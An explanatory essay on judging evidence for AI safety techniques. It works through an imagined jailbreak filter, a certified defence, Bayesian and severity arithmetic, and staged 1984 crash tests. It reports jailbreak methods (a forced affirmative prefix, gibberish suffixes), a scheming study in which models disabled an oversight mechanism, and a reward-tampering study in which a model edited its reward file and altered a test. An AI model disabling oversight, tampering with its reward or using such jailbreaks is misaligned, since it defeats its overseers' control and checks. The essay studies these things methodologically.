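# Demonstrations, proofs and experiments as evidence that an AI safety technique works

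## What are demonstrations, proofs and experiments, and what claims do they support?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or aims that their makers did not intend. Much of this research produces techniques for training a system, screening its inputs and outputs, or inspecting its internal workings. Anyone who proposes a technique has to give others a reason to think it works. They can show it running (a demonstration), prove a theorem about it (a proof), or compare what happens with it and without it (an experiment). Each of these supports a different conclusion, so a reader who confuses them will conclude too much or too little about the technique.

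Many of the techniques concern language models. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A chatbot is a language model set up to hold a conversation. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and users look for jailbreaks, which are ways around the refusals. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites one jailbreak in which the user asks the chatbot to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's", and another in which the user adds a string of gibberish to the end of the request. Strings of only 20 tokens succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

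### An imagined filter

Suppose a developer builds a filter to stop this. The filter is a second, smaller program that scores every request from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to draw out a harmful answer, and blocks any that score above 0.5 from reaching the chatbot. The developer says the filter works by responding to what a request is for, not to particular words in it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a real set of filters that outside testers attacked for thousands of hours.

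A *worked example* follows one case step by step to show how a method is meant to operate. The developer might take a request for a poison gas recipe, explain which of its features raise the score, arrive at 0.91, and note that this exceeds 0.5. A reader learns what the filter is supposed to do, but the developer could have written the example before the filter existed.

An *interactive explainer* is a page or tool that lets the reader change the inputs and see how the method responds. For the filter, it might have a box for typing requests and a slider for the cut-off. A reader who lowers the cut-off to 0.3 sees the filter block a question about cleaning with bleach as well as the gas recipe, and learns the trade-off between missed harm and needless refusal faster than from a paragraph. The page may run the filter itself or a simplified model of it, and the reader can't always tell which.

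In a *demonstration*, a real system or method runs on inputs that someone has chosen. For example, the developer types in ten jailbreaks that worked on the unprotected chatbot last month, and the filter stops all ten. The audience sees the real filter stop real attacks, but doesn't see how the developer picked them or whether the developer tried others and left them out.

A *controlled experiment* is a comparison in which, as far as possible, only the technique under test differs between the conditions. The developer collects 2,000 requests, half of them harmful, gives them all to the same chatbot with and without the filter, and has people grade the answers without knowing which condition produced them. The unfiltered chatbot is the *baseline*, the simpler or untreated alternative that the technique has to improve on. A plain list of forbidden words would be a useful second baseline, because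 the filter is unnecessary if the list does as well.

A *formal proof* is a deduction, often checked by computer, of a stated property from stated assumptions. The precise statement of the property is the *specification*. Kumar and colleagues prove a property of something close to the imagined filter, a procedure called erase-and-check that wraps around an ordinary harm filter. It runs the filter on the full request, then on the request without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens, and it blocks the request if the filter flags any version. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request that the filter flags and appends a string of at most *d* tokens. One of the versions the procedure checks is then exactly the original request, so it blocks the attack. The proof covers every string up to that length, including strings that nobody has thought of yet.

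The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy of the whole procedure under attack. With Llama 2, a language model from Meta, as the filter, that accuracy was 92% on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With a limit of 20 tokens, the procedure still let through 97% of harmless requests. Kumar and colleagues measured the 92% on a sample of plain requests, and the proof extends it to attacked requests as a lower bound.

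### Four claims

The developer could claim any of four things about the filter.

The weakest claim is a *possibility claim*, that the filter can work, meaning that it stops at least one harmful request the chatbot would otherwise have answered. One honest demonstration is enough to establish this. The chatbot must be one that would have answered without the filter, because if it would have refused anyway, even a useless filter would seem to work. How much the same demonstration should raise confidence in a stronger claim depends on how likely the same result would have been if that claim were false.

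A *mechanism claim* adds that the filter works for the reason given. Ten blocked jailbreaks are equally consistent with the developer's account, in which the filter responds to the purpose of a request, and with a filter that blocks anything containing the word "bomb". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to cues his trainer unknowingly gave with his breath. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop called a model unsafe if it gives correct predictions for wrong reasons, according to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025). The reason matters in practice because it determines which new requests the filter will handle, and a filter that only matches words fails as soon as users learn to avoid them.

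To test a mechanism claim, an experimenter has to vary the supposed cause and keep everything else the same. For the filter, that means rewriting harmful requests without the telltale words, and planting those words in harmless ones, such as a history student's question about wartime bombing. Another check is to run the same analysis on a *null model*, a system known to lack the thing being looked for, and see whether the analysis still finds it. The best-known null model is a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner in 2009. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, and the analysis that was usual at the time reported brain regions that tracked the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the episode because methods for explaining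 neural networks can also produce plausible explanations of networks whose internal settings are random. If the developer has a tool that highlights the words behind each score, the corresponding check is to scramble the filter's settings and run the tool again. If the tool still highlights "bomb", its highlighting is not evidence about the mechanism.

The *average claim* is that, across a stated population of requests, the chatbot gives fewer harmful answers overall with the filter than without it. Controlled experiments are designed to test claims like this. Whether a particular experiment supports the claim depends on two kinds of validity.

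*Construct validity* is the extent to which a measurement captures the property it is named after. The filter experiment needs a way to decide which answers are harmful, and an obvious choice, a classifier built to detect toxic language, can be badly wrong. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports that one such classifier flagged only three of 1,040 chatbot responses to an automated jailbreak, and none of the three was among the 48 that counted as successful attacks. Most of the 48 gave harmful instructions in polite language. An experimenter who used that classifier would have found almost no harm with or without the filter, and could have concluded that the filter was useless or that the chatbot had never needed one.

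A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Benchmarks for safety-related properties often had a further problem, because people disagree about what words like "harmlessness" mean.

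A result has *external validity* if it also holds for systems, people and conditions other than those tested. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Requests written by the developer's own staff may likewise differ from what real users type. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Repeating the experiment does not solve this problem because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to cover.

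The strongest claim is the *worst-case claim*, that no harmful request gets through, however cunning. An average is a poor guide here because attackers look for the exceptions. If the filter stops 99.9% of harmful requests, someone who tries a few thousand variations has a fair chance of finding one that gets through. *Science of Safe AI* makes the same distinction for guarantees in general, noting that those that hold with a certain probability are easier to get for complex systems but can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about which inputs will arrive.

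The usual test of a worst-case claim is *red teaming*, a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail. One such input refutes the claim, but even many failed searches show only that these searchers, with these methods, found nothing. In *Should Computer Scientists Experiment More?* (1998), Walter Tichy, a computer scientist at the University of Karlsruhe, adapted a remark of Edsger Dijkstra's to argue that experiments of any kind can show that a theory has bugs but not that it has none. For example, one early defence against jailbreaks caught gibberish strings by measuring how improbable the text was. Kumar and colleagues note that other researchers then built attacks that generate natural-looking text, which evaded the defence.

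Only a proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, and it covers exactly the attacks in its specification. The erase-and-check guarantee holds for even the worst choice of added tokens. It doesn't cover requests that a user rewords instead of adding to, or the 8% of harmful requests that Llama 2 missed with no attack. Kumar and colleagues extend the proof to tokens scattered anywhere in the request, but the number of versions to check then grows exponentially with the number of tokens erased. A deeper obstacle is that "harmful" has no mathematical definition. The proof therefore takes the filter's classification of the plain request as given, and whether that classification is right has to be measured.

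### Showing a danger and showing a remedy

AI safety researchers demonstrate both dangers and remedies. A single case is enough to show that a harm is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that a remedy works. A red teamer who gets working weapon instructions past a filter once has shown that the filter can fail, even if it blocks every later attempt. If a developer shows the filter blocking one such request, that isn't a reason to install it, because the claim that it works covers a great many requests, most of which nobody has made yet.

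A single case can show that a danger exists only if it is a case of that danger. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, raise this objection to research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then let it come across information that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes disabled it. This is good evidence that a model can do such a thing (a capability), but much weaker evidence that it tends to do so without being pushed (a propensity). A claim about a propensity needs control conditions, just as a claim about a remedy does. Laboratory cases also don't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) observes. Neither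 work dismisses the risk for these reasons, and Summerfield and colleagues ask for stricter methods because they think the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

### An older argument in software engineering

Computer scientists debated these questions well before chatbot safety was a concern. In his 1994 Turing Award lecture, Juris Hartmanis proposed that demonstrations could take the place of experiments in computer science, since the field differs enough from other sciences to have its own standards. Tichy disagreed, writing that demonstrations depend on "the observers' imagination and their willingness to extrapolate", though he allowed that they can prove a concept in the engineering sense and give people a reason to look further. *Experimental Evaluation in Computer Science* (Tichy, Lukowicz and colleagues, 1995) had given him grounds for concern, finding that 40% of a random sample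 of computer science papers whose claims needed empirical support offered none. The share was 50% in journals related to software engineering and 15% in a journal of optical engineering.

For *Writing Good Software Engineering Research Papers* (2003), Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University read the abstracts of the papers submitted to the 2002 International Conference on Software Engineering and sorted them by how each author tried to validate the result.

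| Validation | What the author offers | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | A proof, a controlled experiment or another rigorous analysis | 48 | 11 | 23% |
| Evaluation | A check against stated criteria, including pilot projects | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| Experience | Use on real cases by someone other than the author | 34 | 8 | 24% |
| Example | One or more cases, from real systems or toy problems | 82 | 16 | 20% |
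| Example of unclear kind | A case that may be real or a toy | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Persuasion | An argument that the idea ought to work | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| None mentioned | Nothing in the abstract | 84 | 6 | 7% |
| Total | | 300 | 43 | 14% |

Shaw's scheme also includes a class called "blatant assertion", where the author makes no serious attempt at validation, but she doesn't report a separate count for it. Examples were the most common form of support, and they did nearly as well with the programme committee as analysis did. She says realistic examples are more likely to convince than toy ones, and that a working system can be enough when the question is whether something is feasible.

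The acceptance rates measure what one committee found convincing in one year, not what turned out to be true, and some of the groups are very small. Shaw also points out that she classified abstracts rather than whole papers, and that nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. The categories are still useful. The filter's developer can't produce "experience" alone, for example, because another company has to run the filter on its own users and report what happened. But "analysis" combines proofs and controlled experiments, which support different claims about the filter.

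To choose among these, Shaw told her doctoral students to break the main claim of the thesis into clauses and classify each as existential ("we found an instance of"), qualified ("a 25% improvement") or global ("always"). A single positive example can sometimes validate an existential claim, evaluation or a careful look at experience can often support a qualified one, and global claims often need analysis. Students who did this often ended up rewriting their claims. Shaw's three types correspond to the possibility, average and worst-case claims about the filter. The mechanism claim has no counterpart, perhaps because software engineers usually know why their program does what it does, whereas the developer of a trained filter has to find out.

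## How much should a successful demonstration change our minds?

The more likely it is that a successful demonstration would have gone worse if the technique did not work, the more it should raise a reader's confidence. Readers can calculate the increase with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes probabilities, and the imagined filter is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A single pass

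Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the filter works. The developer runs one trial by typing in a jailbreak, and the filter passes if no harmful answer comes out. A working filter passes 95% of such trials. A filter that blocks nothing still passes half of them, because the chatbot itself refuses half the jailbreaks.

Write W for "the filter works", U for "the filter is useless" and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of W after seeing E:

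P(W | E) = P(W) × P(E | W) / P(E)

Here P(E | W) is the probability of the evidence if the filter works. The same formula holds with U in place of W. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest term to work out, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(W | E) / P(U | E) = [P(W) / P(U)] × [P(E | W) / P(E | U)]

The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the filter works than if it is useless. A 20% probability that the filter works is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the likelihood ratio of one pass is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.475, which is a probability of 0.475 / 1.475, or about 32%.

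Statisticians also call this ratio a Bayes factor. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) reproduces a conventional scale on which a factor between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, 10 to 30 is "strong" and anything over 100 is "extreme". On this scale, one pass is anecdotal evidence. A failure would have counted for more. Its ratio is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, which takes the reader from 20% down to about 2%, and it would take nearly four passes to offset.

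The developer can make a single pass much stronger evidence by improving the trial. Suppose he first tries the jailbreaks on the unfiltered chatbot as a baseline and uses only those it answers. A useless filter might then pass 5% of the time instead of 50%. It could still pass occasionally because chatbots don't always give the same reply twice. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and one pass raises the reader's probability that the filter works from 20% to 83%.

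### The best of ten

Suppose the developer runs ten of the original trials and shows the audience one that passed. The audience learns only that at least one of the ten passed. A working filter produces at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.05^10, which is almost exactly 1. A useless filter does so with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or about 0.999. The likelihood ratio is about 1.001, so the audience's belief that the filter works stays at about 20%.

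A single honest trial and the best of ten trials look identical on stage, which is one reason audiences overlook selection. A viewer who doesn't know which one he is watching has to average over both. If he thinks they are equally likely, the probability of seeing a pass is 0.975 with a working filter and about 0.75 with a useless one. The ratio is 1.3, so his belief that the filter works rises to 24% or 25%.

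The developer can provide much stronger evidence with no extra work by choosing ten jailbreaks beforehand, running them all and reporting every result. If the trials are independent, the probability of ten passes is 0.95^10 = 0.599 for a working filter and 0.5^10 = 0.00098 for a useless one, a likelihood ratio of 1.9^10, or about 613. Ten passes therefore raise the reader's odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 613 = 153, which is a probability above 99%. Even someone who began at 2% would end at about 93%.

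| What the developer did | Probability if the filter works | Probability if it is useless | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran one trial, which passed | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Ran ten, showed one pass | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 20% |
| Ran twenty, showed ten passes | 1.000 | 0.588 | 1.7 | 30% |
| Fixed ten in advance, all passed | 0.599 | 0.00098 | 613 | 99% |

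As the third row shows, an audience that sees ten consecutive jailbreaks blocked may have weaker evidence than a single honest trial would provide.

These numbers compare only two hypotheses, and a real filter could fit neither. A mediocre filter that stops 80% of jailbreaks will stop ten out of ten about 11% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for the developer's account over this one is under 6. If all ten jailbreaks contain telltale words, a filter that only matches those words is just as likely to stop them all as one that works as the developer says, so the ratio is exactly 1. A reader who starts with 20% on the developer's account, 20% on word-matching and 60% on the filter being useless ends up split almost evenly between the first two. More trials of the same kind will never raise the reader's confidence in the developer's account above 50%.

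### What a clean record rules out

Ten passes made the reader nearly certain only because we considered just two possible failure rates for the filter, 5% and 50%. We can also use the ten passes to calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

Call the failure rate p. The chance that one trial passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

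p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were any higher than this, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call it an upper bound at 95% confidence. (This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate lies below the bound, which would need a starting belief, as in Bayes' rule.)

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate may still be as high as |
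|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

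The rows for 520 and 2,100 trials come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the bound to eight public sets of test prompts. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest set has 2,100. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight sets contains. If the model fails once in a hundred prompts, 299 are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

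The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that they come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Demonstrations usually violate both assumptions. Three hundred rewordings of one jailbreak are closer to one trial than to three hundred, since a filter that catches the first will probably catch the rest. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a study of software that turns plain English into engineering models, handles the second assumption well. All 604 of its test cases succeeded, and it reports a failure rate below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the mixture it tested, but states explicitly that this does not extend to arbitrary inputs. The gap between test conditions and actual use is wider for a safety filter, because attackers search for inputs it misses.

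A clean record is also weaker evidence if failures could have gone unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking, of any report that a drug caused no harm, how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. If graders spot only half of the harmful answers, the true bound is about twice the one in the table. The toxicity classifier missed all 48 successful jailbreaks, so a clean result from it would be little evidence of safety.

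Sampling also cannot easily distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails very rarely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harmful outputs are rare, the standard method needs an enormous number of samples to show that their rate is above zero.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence around Karl Popper's term "severe test". In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that for data to support a claim, the claim must agree with the data, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. Mayo calls this probability the severity with which the claim has passed.

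For the choice between a working filter and a useless one, severity and the likelihood ratio lead to the same judgements. A useless filter would fail one honest trial half the time, so the severity is 50%. If the developer shows only the best of ten trials, a useless filter would have to fail all ten to leave nothing to show. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, so the severity is 0.1%. If the ten trials are fixed in advance and the filter passes them all, the severity is 99.9%.

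A high likelihood ratio against one alternative doesn't guarantee high severity, because severity has to account for every way the claim could be false. If the claim is that the filter fails on fewer than 5% of jailbreaks, a filter that fails on exactly 5% would still pass all ten trials 60% of the time. Ten passes therefore support the claim with a severity of only 40%, even though the likelihood ratio against a useless filter was 613. They support with 95% severity the claim that the filter fails on fewer than 26% of jailbreaks, the same figure as the zero-failure bound.

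Mayo objects that Bayes factors can strongly favour a claim merely because the rival chosen for comparison did badly. In an example she takes from van Dongen and colleagues, one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the Bayes factor in favour of "90% of swans are white" is infinite, yet nobody has checked whether the figure is 90%, 50% or 30%. Van Dongen and colleagues draw a different lesson, that it makes no sense to call a test severe without naming the alternative, because one white swan is enough to reject "all swans are black" but rejecting "fewer than 80% are white" takes a large sample. Mayo's worry is more pressing for the filter, at least, because a developer who picks the rival will tend to pick a weak one.

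The deeper disagreement is about claims that someone formulates after looking at the results. Suppose the developer tries a useless filter on five jailbreaks in each of twenty categories of harm, then searches for a category in which it passed all five. If he finds one, say requests about explosives, and announces that the filter works there, the likelihood ratio for that category is 1.9^5, about 25, which counts as strong evidence on the conventional scale. Under Mayo's method, the search counts against his claim, because a useless filter has a 47% chance of passing all five in at least one category.

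A Bayesian can reply that a claim nobody made beforehand deserves a low starting probability. Mayo answers that the problem is the test's ability to find errors, not how believable the claim was. A better Bayesian reply uses the results from the other nineteen categories. If the filter did no better than chance in those, its perfect score on explosives was probably luck. But only a reader who has seen the results for all twenty categories can reason this way, so in practice both approaches require the developer to report the whole search.

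Fixing both hypotheses beforehand limits how often the likelihood ratio will mislead us. A useless filter then has at most a 1/c chance of producing a ratio of c or more in favor of the filter working. This is because each record with such a ratio is at least c times less probable if the filter is useless than if it works, and the probabilities of all those records, assuming the filter works, can't add up to more than 1. Mayo accepts this but points out that it requires two exact hypotheses, chosen in advance, one of which is true, and real tests seldom meet those conditions.

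Van Dongen and colleagues concede that a Bayes factor comes out the same whether or not the test was severe. They say severity comes from the experiment's design, where the experimenter can choose hypotheses that make sharply different predictions. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Paul Meehl, one weather theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a thirty-day month, 4,060 patterns of wet and dry days would fit the first theory and only one would fit the second, so the second earns far more credit if it turns out right. Similarly, a filter's developer could reasonably predict that it will block 27 of a given set of 30 attacks, but correctly naming in advance the three that will get through would be much better evidence that he understands why the filter works.

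Mayo intends severity to measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, so a reader who wants to know how far to change their mind still needs Bayes' rule. Severity is most useful for checking the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the result if the claim is false. A careless reader estimates it by considering only the rival explanation that the developer mentioned.

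### Claims that one case can settle

One success proves an existence claim, such as the claim that the filter can block a request, and one failure refutes a universal claim, such as the worst-case claim that it never misses. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is infinite in the first case and zero in the second. If the filter never blocked anything, the probability of seeing it block a request would be 0, so one genuine block should convince anyone who did not rule out the possibility from the start. Likewise, if the filter never missed, the probability of seeing a miss would be 0, so one miss refutes the worst-case claim.

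A demonstration proves an existence claim only if the observation is correct. If a grader wrongly reports a block 2% of the time, one reported block has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.02 = 50 in favour of the existence claim. That is strong evidence but not proof, and checking the transcript would be more informative than a second demonstration.

### Demo papers

Much of the best-known research on dangerous AI behaviour consists of existence claims. *Demo papers they're fine I guess* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls such work "demo papers", meaning experimental existence proofs for some phenomenon, usually a bad one. Its examples are three studies from the AI company Anthropic and one from Apollo, an organisation that tests models for scheming.

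The post works through one of the Anthropic studies, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, from June 2024. Developers often train a model by having a program score its behaviour and using the score as the reward. Reward hacking, which the post describes as well established, means earning a high score in ways the developers did not intend. In reward tampering, the model goes further and changes the program that computes the score. The study was designed to show that reward tampering could happen.

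The researchers first trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly bad behaviour, though none involved tampering with its reward. They then put the model in a setting where it could edit a file called compute_reward.py to return a large number, but it also had to alter an accompanying test. According to the post, the model did this very rarely, often told the user openly what it had done, and did not do it without the special training. Because of these limits, the post puts quotation marks around almost every word of the finding, including "possible".

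According to the post, demo papers are unusual in two ways. First, they need a more elaborate set-up than an ordinary controlled experiment, which is kept as simple as possible, because they try to produce today a behaviour that may matter only in future systems. Many engineering papers in machine learning are also elaborate, but they usually have a plain measure of success, such as accuracy on a benchmark that few people dispute. Second, the measure of success in a demo paper is partly a matter of opinion. For example, reasonable readers disagree about whether editing a conveniently named file is a realistic case of reward tampering.

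According to the post, readers tend to divide by their prior views. Those who already expect an AI catastrophe welcome the concrete example, while those who don't expect one object that the set-up is too artificial. Under Bayes' rule they can reach different conclusions, but if they agreed on the likelihood ratio, their odds would change by the same factor. They disagree about how probable the laboratory result would have been if the danger never arose outside the laboratory. If enough special training would produce tampering in almost any capable model, that probability is high, and the result should not change anyone's estimate of real-world risk very much. The post advises being charitable about odd choices in the set-up and sceptical about extrapolation, which seems right for a claim that something can happen.

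Behavior outside the laboratory provides separate evidence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written in his newsletter that several problems that were once academic worries, including systems that hack their environments for more reward, have since appeared in production systems. This is more direct evidence about reward hacking than about tampering with the reward program itself.

### Demonstrations of remedies

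The post is about dangers, and only part of it applies to remedies. Demonstrating a remedy also proves that something exists, often with an equally elaborate set-up and an equally debatable measure of success. But this proof is worth less, because it is nearly always trivial to show that some remedy exists. For example, a program that blocks every request also blocks the harmful ones.

Complexity also weakens the evidence for a remedy more than the evidence for a failure. If a model tampered with its reward only under six special conditions, it still tampered, and the remaining question is how likely those conditions are. But when a filter needs six special conditions to work, the developer's customers have to reproduce all of them. The developer may also have tried several versions of each condition before the demonstration, in which case the best-of-ten arithmetic applies again.

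Passing a trial is weaker evidence that a technique works when the measure of success is debatable. Suppose the person judging the trial can call borderline answers harmless, so that a useless filter now passes 80% of the time and a working one 98%. The likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 1.9 to about 1.2, and the reader who began with a 20% chance that the filter works ends at 23%.

A demonstrated remedy has the full force of an existence proof only when people had good reason to think it was impossible. Suppose experts believed that no filter could stop a certain jailbreak without also refusing the harmless questions that resemble it. Because that claim covers all filters, a single filter that stops the jailbreak and lets the harmless questions through, on cases the experts picked, refutes it.

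## Why do demonstrations persuade, and what are they good for?

*Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988), by the sociologist of science Harry Collins, distinguishes experiments from displays, which can look the same to an audience. People running an experiment do not know how it will come out, while people putting on a display already know and arrange the event to produce that result. A chemistry teacher who drops sodium into water in front of a class is putting on a display. This is not dishonest, but a pupil who took it for an experiment would overestimate the chance that it could have turned out differently. Collins drew the distinction from two crashes that engineers staged in 1984, one in Britain and one in California.

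### The train and the flask

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy containers called flasks, which much of the public did not trust. The board's engineers had tested scale models. According to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*, the board had resisted full-size tests because of their cost, but agreed to them after critics asked whether a real flask would behave like the models. In March 1984 its engineers dropped a full-size flask nine metres, and it met the international regulations by a large margin.

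On 17 July the board drove a train with a 140-ton locomotive into the same flask at 100 miles an hour, in front of television cameras and, according to RAIL, 1,500 invited guests. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020) reports that engineers had pressurised the flask to 100 pounds per square inch and that it lost only 0.29 pounds per square inch. Sir Walter Marshall, the board's chairman, said on camera that people who were not convinced by this were "not going to be convinced by anything". Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, interpret this as a claim that the test showed the flasks to be safe.

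The crash showed only that one flask survived one collision. The claim that the flasks are safe also covers many other accidents, such as a fall from a viaduct or a long fire in a tunnel. The board's engineers had better grounds for that general claim, because the crash came at the end of a programme of over a hundred tests on models, components and other test pieces. Blythe, of the CEGB, says its aims included finding out whether scale models predict how full-size flasks behave and whether the regulators' tests resemble real accidents. The models predicted the full-size results, with some important exceptions. After these tests, an engineer would have expected the flask to survive the train whether or not it had a weakness in some other kind of accident, so the likelihood ratio between "safe" and "has an undiscovered weakness" was close to 1.

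An outsider could reasonably learn more from the crash than the engineer did, but more about the CEGB than about the flask. In its brochure for the day, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the board wrote that it had arranged the crash "to demonstrate its confidence". An organisation with private doubts would have been less willing to risk a leak on live television, so a viewer who suspected the board of hiding bad results had some reason to reconsider. A viewer who thought the engineers were sincere but had overlooked a kind of accident had no such reason, because sincere engineers would have staged the crash too.

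### The airliner and the fuel

When an airliner's fuel tanks tear open in a crash landing, the rushing air turns the spilled kerosene into a fine mist that catches fire easily. Yaffee's *Antimisting Fuel Research and Development for Commercial Aircraft* puts the deaths from fires after otherwise survivable crashes at about 135 a year worldwide. FM-9, a long-chain polymer developed in Britain as a fuel additive, made kerosene less prone to form mist. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran more than 300 tests on a rig that spilled fuel from a wing into fast-moving air. With 0.3% FM-9 in the fuel, no mist fireball formed at speeds up to 150 knots, and the additive gave partial protection up to 200.

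The FAA then planned to crash a real airliner. Its *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) gives the original purpose as demonstrating the fuel's effectiveness, but its list of technical objectives includes verifying that the fuel could prevent or suppress a fireball. In Collins's terms, demonstrating effectiveness is the purpose of a display, while verifying it is the purpose of an experiment. The FAA also intended the results to support new regulations.

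The plan was for a pilot on the ground to land an empty Boeing 720 by remote control, with its wheels up and its wings level. Eight steel posts would then slice open the wings but leave the cabin intact. On 1 December 1984, the left wing dropped and hit the ground before the aircraft reached the posts. The aircraft swung about 45 degrees to the left, and a post destroyed an engine on the right wing. The leaking fuel caught fire at once, and the fire took more than an hour to put out.

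NASA helped to run the test, and its fact sheet *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) gives the usual reading, that the crash showed the treated fuel did not work. The FAA dropped its plan to make airlines use it. Hayduk, also at NASA, gave a different account in *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration* (1986). He called the crash much more severe than planned, and wrote that most people considered it unrepresentative of the survivable crashes in which the additive would help. Much of the fuel that escaped had also lost its protection, because jet engines run poorly on treated fuel and each engine had a device called a degrader that broke down the polymer additive first. The crash exposed large quantities of this degraded fuel to unexpectedly hot ignition sources.

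The fireball refutes the claim that the additive prevents a large fire in every survivable crash, since the FAA and NASA both concluded that this crash was survivable. The rig tests supported a claim about treated fuel spilling into air within a certain range of speeds, and the fireball is much weaker evidence against that claim. Even if the additive did everything the rig tests suggested, it could still have failed when a steel post drove into a running engine full of degraded fuel. After the crash, Yaffee still judged the goal achievable.

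Supporters of the additive replied that it had prevented an even hotter fire. Nobody could check this, because nobody had crashed a second Boeing 720 in the same way with ordinary kerosene. A success would have been hard to interpret too. If the aircraft had not burned, sceptics could have said that ordinary fuel might not have burned either. The planners had partly allowed for this by fitting a flame generator in the tail to ignite any fuel mist.

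To television viewers, the flask looked plainly safe and the fuel plainly useless, but specialists were less sure of both. Collins calls this effect "distance lends enchantment" in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. The further people are from the scientific work, the more decisive its results look, because they don't see the choices and doubts that went into it. Similarly, someone watching the imagined filter block ten jailbreaks doesn't know which requests the developer left out or how he set the cut-off.

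### Why an explanation feels like understanding

Viewers also overrate how well they understand what they have seen. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

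People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain it. The drop was about half a standard deviation (0.49), calculated from two of the original studies. People overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Expertise does not reliably prevent this, since graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field.

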